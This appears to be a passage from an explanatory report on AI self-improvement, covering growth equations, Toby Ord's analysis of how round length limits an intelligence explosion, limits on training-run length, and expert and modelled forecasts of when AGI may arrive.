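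| Staff numbers, with researchers and engineers listed separately | How much human labour goes into research |
| Share of technical advances that AI produced | AI's direct contribution |
| Results per dollar for AI, people and mixed teams on real training problems | Whether AI can replace researchers or only assist them |

*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, agrees that existing evidence is insufficient and that better access to such indicators would be valuable. But it warns that new data may not settle the dispute, because experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works. Someone who thinks progress depends on rare, original ideas could see AI write a rising share of improvements and still expect a plateau.

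A company could test the least certain term directly with a controlled trial, giving some research teams its newest model and others an older one, then comparing their progress after a few months. If the models were one ECI point apart, the company would be looking for a 15 per cent difference, which ordinary differences between teams could easily hide. A five-point gap would make the effect much easier to detect, because teams with the newer model would have to be more than twice as productive to meet the threshold.

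## How short each round of improvement could become

A loop strong enough to sustain itself could still run slowly, because every round takes time. The growth equations leave out this delay. In August 2026, Ord, of the University of Oxford, worked out what happens when a model includes it. He found that the length of one round, called the generation time, determines whether growth can accelerate to infinity, as the simplest equations predict, or can only become very fast.

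### An equation that reaches infinity

The simplest equation for a self-improving system is:

dA/dt = k × A^p

A is the system's ability, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and k is a constant. The exponent p measures how strongly ability feeds back into progress. In the growth equation that Chan and colleagues use, p equals 1 + λ − β, so p is above 1 exactly when r, the returns to research effort, is above 1.

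If p is 1, A grows exponentially, by a constant percentage, and every doubling takes the same time. If p is 2, k is 1, A starts at 1 and time is in years, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Going from 2 to 4 is twice as far as going from 1 to 2, but A is rising four times as fast. The doublings take 1/2 of a year, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to one year. A therefore passes every number before the year is over, and the end of that year is the equation's singularity.

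The same thing happens for any p above 1, because each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. In Chan and colleagues' favourable example, p is 1.39 and the fraction is 76 per cent. The first nine doublings take about 17 months, and the infinitely many that follow would together take less than two more. Lowering p towards 1 only postpones the singularity. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, showed that with k and the starting value both at 1, setting p to 1.01 moves it from year 1 to year 100.

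Chan and colleagues do not expect infinite progress, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and chips run at a finite speed. The question is what the equation gets wrong before progress reaches those limits.

### Faster than exponential, but always finite

One problem is the assumption that speed depends on a power of A. Suppose it is proportional to A × log A instead. The percentage growth rate then rises by the same amount with every doubling, and the doubling times eventually become roughly proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These times keep getting shorter, but their total has no limit, because 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, as do the next four terms and the eight after that. A therefore grows faster than any exponential without ever reaching infinity.

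Ord compares many such rules. In this selection, t* is the date of the singularity:

| Speed of improvement | How A grows, roughly | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | In a straight line | No |
| √A | t² | No |
| A | e^t | No |
| A × log A | e^(e^t) | No |
| A × (log A)² | e^(1/(t* − t)) | Yes |
| A² | 1/(t* − t) | Yes |

A rule like A × log A could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as the total grows, because they learn from one another. Ord thinks this is possible but unlikely to hold exactly, because duplicated work or harder ideas could easily slow growth further.

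Moravec had found the same boundary in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). In his model, computers produce knowledge and knowledge makes computers faster. If total computing power is proportional to knowledge, both grow exponentially. If knowledge also increases the number of computers, computing power grows with the square of knowledge, and both reach infinity in a finite time. Moravec was surprised that such a small change to the model had this effect.

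### Why rounds matter

Ord's larger objection is that these equations treat improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately produced further gains. The volume of microphone feedback rises in steps, even if it seems continuous, because the sound takes time to travel from the loudspeaker to the microphone. At a distance of 30 metres, each step lasts about a tenth of a second. The steps in AI development can last months or years.

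If the system in the p = 2 example improves only once a year, by adding A² to A, then A starts at 1 and reaches 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 over five years. In the continuous version, A reaches infinity at the end of the first year, when here it has only doubled.

Growth in rounds can still be extremely fast. The fifth round alone contains almost 11 doublings, so the average doubling takes about five weeks, and later ones take less. But only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so a shrinking doubling time is not evidence of an approaching singularity. Rising growth rates are not evidence of one either. Ord calculates that if some measure of AI grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, and the pattern continued, its size after t months would be roughly proportional to e^(0.05t²), which is finite at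 every date.

For a singularity, the rounds themselves have to shrink. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of successive rounds, and let G₁, G₂, G₃ and so on be the amounts they add to A. Ord's theorem is that A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if both of these hold:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … converges, meaning that it adds up to a finite time
- G₁ + G₂ + G₃ + … diverges, meaning that it grows beyond every limit

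If the lengths of the rounds do not add up to a finite time, the system completes only finitely many rounds by any date, so A is still finite. If the combined gains stay below some limit, so does A, even after infinitely many rounds. If the lengths do add up to a finite time and the combined gains grow beyond every limit, then for any level, some round takes A past it before that time is up. A therefore goes to infinity by that date.

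Ord calls the first requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. Very large gains cannot make up for failing it. Suppose round n of a system's improvement lasts 1/n days and multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it has more than 600 digits after four rounds, or about two days. But it never reaches infinity in a finite time, because the round lengths have no finite total. A second system has slightly shorter rounds, 1/n^1.01 days for round n, and adds only 1/n to A each time. Its A reaches infinity after about 101 days, although it has grown by only about 2 when the first system's A has 600 digits.

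So we can't conclude much from the theorem about which process is more dangerous in its first few months. But it rules out using a curve that goes to infinity as a forecast unless we have a reason to think the rounds can keep getting shorter.

### Solomonoff's faster researchers

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, modeled how rounds of improvement could shorten. He assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and that the halving time would fall to two years once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. Cheaper computing would make more artificial scientists affordable, and they would make computing cheaper still. If annual spending were a tenth of the initial cost of an artificial community that size, his equations reached infinity in about 11 years. He expected the equations to break down before then, but thought the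 scientific workforce was very likely to grow at least a hundredfold in that time.

Ord tells a simpler version, which resembles Yudkowsky's example of engineers who run on the chips they design. If the first doubling of chip speed takes 2 years and each doubling halves the time to the next, the total is:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Both conditions hold, so chip speed becomes infinite at the end of year 4. Now suppose that no round can take less than 3 months, however fast the researchers think. The first four doublings still take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, but every later doubling also takes 3 months.

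| Years since the start | Chip speed with no minimum | Chip speed with a 3-month minimum | Chip speed if every doubling takes 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 | 3.7 |
| 4 | Infinite | 32 | 4 |
| 5 | | 512 | 5.7 |
| 6 | | 8,192 | 8 |

The minimum round length makes no difference for the first three and three-quarter years. After that, growth is exponential again, but at 16-fold a year instead of 1.4-fold. If each round added a fixed amount of speed instead of doubling it, growth would eventually become linear.

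### What sets the minimum for each loop

For AI the rounds range from seconds to decades, and different things limit them.

| What improves | Rough length of a round now | What could shorten it | What sets the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code around a model | Seconds to days | Faster models and more tests at once | Time to test whether a change helps |
| Post-training | Hours for small models, weeks for large ones | More chips and shorter practice tasks | Time for each attempt, and updates that have to follow one another |
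| Full training run | 3 months or more | More chips and more efficient training | Updates that have to follow one another |
| Chip generation | Two to three years | Automated design and checking | Months of manufacturing steps and tests |
| New chip factory | Two to four years | Better planning and eventually robots | Construction and delivery of specialised machines |

Entirely new manufacturing technology takes longer still. Ord puts a successor to today's extreme ultraviolet machines in the range of decades.

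The shortest loop meets the first condition most easily but has trouble with the second. The research agent AIDE² found seven successive improvements to its own code in eight days. But Ord thinks it very unlikely that an agent could improve without limit by rewriting the code around an unchanged model. If each rewrite brought half the gain of the last, even a million rewrites an hour would add no more than twice the first gain in total. A new model could make further rewrites worthwhile, but the pace would then depend on how often new models arrive.

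Post-training can improve an existing model without starting again, so it might carry progress through several rounds between full training runs. The shortest time it can take depends on the length of the tasks. If a model needs 1,000 updates in a row, and each update has to wait for attempts that take half an hour, training takes about three weeks, even with enough chips to run all the attempts for one update at the same time. Longer tasks, such as whole research projects, would raise that minimum.

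### Could training runs become much shorter?

Chan and colleagues think full training runs are probably the most important delay in the software loop, but know of no direct evidence on how much they would slow progress. Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020.

That trend would probably reverse if progress sped up, because a long run locks in the methods available when it started. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, calculated the best length for a developer with a fixed deadline. Waiting another week to start gives the developer better methods but leaves less time to train. If methods improve at a continuous rate g and the run would last for a time L, waiting pays off as long as g is greater than 1/L. The best length is therefore:

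L = 1/g

If training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months and nothing else improves, the best length for a training run is about six and a half months. If it doubles every month, the best length falls to about six weeks. Faster progress would give companies a reason to shorten their runs, but wouldn't by itself enable them to.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software* (2025) describes one way to shorten each round. When training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train a better model in the same time, or an equally good one in half the time. Suppose software normally has to double five times before the pace of research doubles. A sixth doubling, used entirely to shorten training runs, would let the whole cycle go twice as fast. Retraining would then slow the acceleration without stopping it. It matters more in extreme scenarios, where one doubling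 would otherwise double the pace and the company now needs two.

The slowdown is larger if full automation arrives suddenly, before companies have shortened their training runs. Forethought simulated this case, with software efficiency initially doubling about once a month. In one simulation, efficiency became infinite after 5 months if improvements took effect immediately, 10 months if the first training run took 30 days, and 16 months if it took 100 days. Forethought concluded that a software explosion would probably take more than 10 months unless training runs were already much shorter when it began, or improvements that require no retraining contributed a great deal.

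These dates still depend on the assumption that training runs can shrink without limit. Each adjustment to a model's weights starts from the result of the last, so extra chips can process bigger batches of text but cannot make all the adjustments at once. If a run needed a million adjustments and each took at least one second, the run would take at least about 12 days. Better methods might reduce the number of adjustments or the time for each, but no one knows by how much. Ord has good reason to expect that every loop has some minimum length, but his argument does not establish whether the minimum for training is a month or an hour.

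### More labour is not more intelligence

Even a real singularity in one of these models would not mean infinite intelligence. Many of them describe what Ord calls a labour explosion, in which the amount of labour grows but its quality stays the same. He accepts this as a rough lower limit, because AI researchers could also work on making AI smarter, and presumably would whenever that helped more. But a model of growing labour cannot show how much smarter AI would become. Even with unlimited computing power, current methods might still fail on work that no program can score.

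Part of the difficulty is that intelligence has no agreed unit. Chess ratings have risen roughly in a straight line, but the Elo scale is logarithmic, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. The choice of scale affects whether growth counts as faster than exponential, but not whether there is a singularity, since a quantity and its logarithm go to infinity together.

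Some measures can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. A program that fails once in 100 tasks averages 100 tasks between failures. If it stops failing, that average becomes infinite, though its success rate rises only from 99 to 100 per cent. METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this, so a system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on one kind of task but might still be unable to learn continually or have original ideas.

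### A fast explosion with an end

Ord expects an intelligence explosion, if one occurs, to go through several phases. Progress starts at the exponential pace that human researchers can sustain. As AI takes over the work, the rounds get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the rounds reach their minimum length, growth is exponential again, but much faster than before, until AI approaches an upper limit. That limit could be far below perfect intelligence, for example because neural networks or the available training data cannot support anything better.

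In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord said that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, but that even a temporary speed-up could be very dangerous. His paper gives the example of AI making research ten times as fast, with the pace constant after that. The progress curve would keep its old shape, but each year would bring a decade's worth of advances, and governments and safety researchers would have a tenth of the time to respond to each new ability.

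He suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for main training runs and for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Shorter rounds would be a warning that the faster phase had begun. Long rounds would be less reassuring, because a minimum length does not limit how much a system can improve in one round. If a company released a new model only every three months but each was far more capable than the last, people would have few chances to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems before much stronger ones replaced them.

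## When experts expect AGI

Predicting a date for AGI from a growth equation requires a starting point and a rate of progress, and experts disagree about both. Forecasts published in 2026 range from 2027 to the second half of the century. They come from surveys, trend extrapolation, and models of how AI speeds up research. Forecasters also use "AGI" to refer to different events.

### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

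In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues, the largest survey of its kind at the time. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The dates respondents forecast are now mainly of historical interest, but the survey is still the clearest evidence of how much a forecast can depend on the question asked.

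AI Impacts asked some survey respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast was a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. It asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast was 10 per cent by 2037 and 50 per cent by 2116. Both groups were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work that specifically calls for a human, such as jury service.

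The 69-year gap is strange because occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able, or nearly able, to do every job. The gap also exceeded 60 years in Grace and colleagues' 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it is not a fluke. They do not know the cause, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the people forecasting tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The other group first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job they thought machines would take over last. Thinking about specific jobs first may have made full automation harder to imagine.

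The answer format also affected the forecasts. Half of the respondents received a probability, such as 50 per cent, and estimated the year, while the other half received a year and estimated the probability. For the question about tasks, the 50 per cent point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second.

Opinion had also moved quickly. In 2022 the 50 per cent date for every task was 2060, only one year earlier than it had been six years before. Over the next year, during which ChatGPT appeared, it became 13 years earlier. The date for every occupation became 48 years earlier between 2022 and 2023.

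A single date also doesn't show how much the respondents disagree. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement. Suppose half the respondents were certain that AGI would arrive before 2040 and the other half were certain that it would arrive after 2100. The averaged curve would stay at 50 per cent from 2040 to 2100, so the headline date could be 2070 even though no respondent thought AGI would arrive then.

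The date by which experts expect AGI has stayed roughly the same, so the expected wait has shortened, contrary to the common joke that AGI is always the same distance away. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which respondents gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050. A decade later, a survey with different respondents and definitions found even odds of a similar milestone by 2047.

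Other surveys cover methods instead of dates. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that 76 per cent of 475 researchers told the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025 that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. A researcher could believe that AGI needs a new idea and still expect someone to find it soon, although the result is sometimes read as a prediction that AGI will arrive late.

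### What the expert panel means by 2050

The newest large set of forecast dates for AGI comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

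The panel used an unusually exact definition of AGI: a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The panelists forecast when more than half of them would agree that such a system existed.

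The median expert thought there was an 80 per cent chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it did arrive by then, the median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, but their median date was 2047.

News reports usually shorten this to "experts expect AGI in 2050", which leaves out the condition. Multiplying by the 80 per cent gives rough overall chances:

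- by 2039: 0.8 × 0.25 = 20 per cent
- by 2050: 0.8 × 0.50 = 40 per cent
- by 2065: 0.8 × 0.75 = 60 per cent

The date with even odds is therefore closer to 2057, but the experts also see a one in five chance of AGI within about 13 years.

Asking LEAP panelists to predict the panel's own verdict has caused trouble before. In an earlier round, they estimated what share of the panel would eventually pick a scenario of rapid progress as the closest match to reality, and the average was 23 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented this as a 23 per cent probability, then revised the text after readers of its *Introducing LEAP* objected. A panelist who was certain that 23 per cent of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, and that the rest would choose slower ones, would give the same answer while thinking the rapid scenario had no chance of winning the vote. The AGI question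 is better in this respect, because panelists gave a probability that a majority would agree.

### The scenario that went late and then early

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, bases its forecasts on models of AI research. It became known in April 2025 for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over coding, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The writers considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median estimates were somewhat later. The most likely year can be earlier than the median if, for example, 2027 has a 15 per cent chance and each later year slightly less, since most of the probability then lies after 2027.

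The AI Futures Project pushed its dates back in January 2026, and many people read this as an admission that the scenario had failed. By April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Voss was still reporting the January dates in October.

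In August the group published a simple way to estimate that date. It starts from the speed-up that AI gives to programmers, subtracts 1 to get the gain, and assumes that the gain doubles at regular intervals:

months to go = doubling time × log₂((speed-up needed − 1) ÷ (speed-up now − 1))

Kokotajlo thought that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubled every 5 months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-times speed-up. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028.

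The result is sensitive to the starting point. The AI Futures Project mentions 1.04 as roughly the lowest speed-up Kokotajlo considered possible. If the speed-up starts at that value and the other two values stay the same, the gain has to grow 475-fold and the date moves to the spring of 2030. This is still much earlier than LEAP's median, though the milestone is narrower.

In the most recent revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance, depending on the forecaster, that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

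METR's assessment of Anthropic was the biggest reason for the change. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Even in the most aggressive of the group's models, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4 per cent. The group reran its model and kept only the simulated histories that matched the new figure. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those histories was February 2027. Simpler methods, such as extrapolating the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated, gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028.

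The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of them use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures. METR called its 80 per cent figure a guess and said it would not be surprised if the overall acceleration were only 1.3 times. In that case, AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times instead of 1.7, and much of the reason for the revision would disappear. Lifland and colleagues also could not determine why their model had been wrong, so it is hard to know how much to trust the corrected version.

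Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the group's proposal that governments and companies delay superintelligence until 2040. An early forecast makes that proposal more urgent. However, the group publishes its assumptions, and in January it moved its forecast dates later, even though this weakened its case.

### From 27 hours to a working year

Anyone can extend the trend in METR's time horizons, which had reached 27 hours by November 2026 and were doubling every 3.6 months. The time until the horizon reaches a given length is:

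months to go = 3.6 × log₂(length ÷ 27 hours)

A working month of 167 hours is about six times as long as 27 hours. Reaching that length takes 2.6 doublings, or about 9 months, which gives a date of late summer 2027. A working year of 2,000 hours is 74 times as long as 27 hours and takes 6.2 doublings, or about 22 months, which gives a date of autumn 2028.

These dates depend heavily on the assumptions. If each doubling took seven months, the year-long task would not come within reach until mid-2030. Requiring 80 per cent success instead of 50 per cent would also delay each date by about a year, if a model's horizon is a tenth as long at the higher rate.

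Even if the trend continues exactly, it would not show that AGI will arrive in 2028. The 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software. A year of a scientist's or manager's work is rarely one long task of that kind. It includes deciding what to work on, noticing that a plan has failed and remembering what a colleague said months earlier. A system could reach a horizon of 2,000 hours and still lack the lasting memory that some definitions of AGI require, or do worse than people at most jobs.

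The AI Futures Project finds it unclear which time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. It adds that people strongly disagree about how far the doubling time will keep shrinking. A year-long horizon would also be hard to check, because METR would have to time skilled people on tasks that take them a year, and the model being tested would be long out of date by the time they finished.

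### Forecasts of self-improvement

Some forecasters have estimated the chance that technological progress will accelerate, instead of the date of AGI. In 2023 AI Impacts asked survey respondents to assess the argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct.

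Their answers to related questions were more cautious about timing. The median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance of dramatically faster technological progress within two years of machines outperforming people at every task, and 80 per cent within thirty years. For AI vastly better than people in all professions, the figures were 10 per cent after two years and 60 per cent after thirty.

In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, experts gave a 20 per cent chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters gave 8 per cent. METR later estimated that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled. That estimate covers only one company and one kind of task, so it does not settle the forecast, but 8 per cent now looks low.

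Jack Clark gives a much higher estimate, with at least a 60 per cent chance that an AI will be able to build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. But he and the superforecasters were predicting different things, since a company could automate all its research and still not triple the pace of that research, for instance because experiments had to wait for chips. Clark also works for a company whose value depends partly on such systems being developed.

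Researchers can worry about self-improvement without expecting it soon. In interviews described by the newsletter The Attack Surface, 20 of 25 people ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. Such a ranking combines how likely an event is with how bad it would be, so readers can't infer a probability from it.

### People with something to gain

When *AI 2027* appeared, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. According to the website The Gentle Light, OpenAI's Sam Altman has since said that the company might miss its March 2028 target for an automated AI researcher. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. One signatory, Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote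 that the leading laboratories will soon have AI that is more intelligent than the most capable humans by nearly any measure.

People who work at AI companies have seen models that outsiders have not. Predicting an early date for AGI also helps them raise money and recruit staff. But the 1,171 signatories wanted the US government to help develop ways of slowing their own industry down, which is unlikely to attract investors. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, saying that his employer and OpenAI were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He gave up a job, so his motive was probably not money, but people who join such companies tend to believe in short timelines before they join.

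The investor Nathan Benaich of Air Street Capital ended his 2026 *State of AI Report* with the prediction "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, objects that Benaich does not define AGI, so nobody will be able to grade the prediction fairly. Benaich did publicly grade his ten predictions for the previous year, counting two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

Prominent sceptics have interests too, though these more often concern their reputations. François Chollet argued in 2024 that the industry's focus on language models had set AGI back by five to ten years. He created the ARC puzzles, which matter more if the tests that language models do well on are misleading. The psychologist Gary Marcus is best known for criticising language models. In July 2025 the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who invests in AI companies, correctly predicted that AI would soon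 make major mathematical discoveries. Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

### Fast on tests, slow on everything else

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts from the past two years with what happened, including his own, made for LEAP in August 2025.

| What they forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32 per cent by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030 | 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026 |
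| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23 per cent by the end of 2026 | 53 per cent by the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4 per cent by the end of 2025 | 5.7 per cent |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

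The last forecast comes from AI Impacts' newest survey, of more than 1,000 researchers, and missed by almost three decades. LEAP's experts were also badly divided on this subject in 2025, a year before AI solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical questions. A quarter of them put the chance that AI would solve one by 2040 at 81 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 30 per cent or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

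AI systems nearly reached LEAP's end-of-year forecast for time horizons before the survey had closed. In spring 2026, the median expert expected the longest time horizon at 80 per cent success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts did better, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments that the leaders predicted within six months usually took six to eighteen. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to contradict this, since only one of the five well-known predictions it had settled by September came true. In one of the four misses, Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025. By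 May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's code. The prediction missed its deadline and was wrong for the world as a whole, but it would have been nearly right if it had covered only the leading companies and allowed another year. The ledger also selects the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are probably less accurate than average.

*AI 2027* has been more accurate than most forecasts. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged that AI was progressing at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised this to about 75 per cent. The scenario underestimated revenue, giving its leading company annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. It also had China's government merging the country's AI projects, which has not happened.

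Forecasters have not always underestimated the pace of AI progress. Researchers in the later surveys placed 15 of the 18 milestones from AI Impacts' 2016 survey further in the future than their predecessors had. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. The recent record therefore supports predicting earlier dates for tests with clear answers. It is weaker evidence about when AI will meet broad definitions of AGI, which depend on work that few tests cover, and nobody can yet check a forecast for 2050.

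Forecasters also tend to revise their timelines in the same direction at the same time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* tracks well-known individuals and finds that they mostly moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in 2026. Such shared shifts would be less likely if each person had weighed the evidence independently, though they were all watching the same new models.

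Survey results also depend on who is asked. AI Impacts found that most groups of researchers responded to its survey at similar rates, which makes a serious bias from non-response less likely. But people who publish on AI may be more optimistic about it than other scientists. Respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia also expected machines to outperform people sooner than those with degrees from North America. A discussion of the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* raises the similar problem that people become leaders in AI safety partly because they are worried about AI, and probably also because they expect it soon.

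### Different facts or different definitions?

The forecasts look less chaotic once the event stands next to the date.

| Who and when | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50 per cent by 2047 |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50 per cent by 2116 |
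| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AI beats strong professionals at 90 per cent of tasks in every non-physical occupation | 80 per cent before 2100, and if so, probably by 2050 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can replace all of a company's human researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 per cent before 2028 |

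The difference between 2047 and 2116 comes from the wording of the questions, not a disagreement about AI, because the questions describe nearly the same event and went to researchers from the same survey. The 2027 and 2050 forecasts use different definitions, one covering a company's researchers and the other every occupation, so someone could hold both without contradiction.

The AI Futures Project and LEAP's experts disagree about the facts. The project's last milestone demands more skill than LEAP's definition, because AI has to beat top experts, not just the 90th percentile. Yet the project thinks it could well arrive more than twenty years sooner. LEAP's conditions on cost, commercial release and a majority vote might add a few years, but not two decades. Some of the gap may exist because the panel answered before METR's assessment of Anthropic. The rest is a disagreement about whether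 fast progress on checkable tasks will soon spread to all other tasks.

Formal criteria don't remove the problem. A long-running question on the forecasting site Metaculus counts AGI as having arrived when one system can pass a two-hour conversation test against expert judges, do well on exams and programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car. A system without good robotic hands could take over most office work and still fail. Another could pass and be unable to manage a project for a month. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* also finds fault with these criteria. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the test was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed, and superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance by 2030 and 20.5 per cent by 2050, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

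A survey could measure the two kinds of disagreement separately by giving every forecaster the same four or five definitions on the same day. If one person predicted an automated researcher in 2028 and AGI as LEAP defines it in 2045, the 17-year difference would come from the definitions. Two people who gave those dates for the same definition would disagree about the facts, and they could look for an earlier event on which their forecasts also differ.
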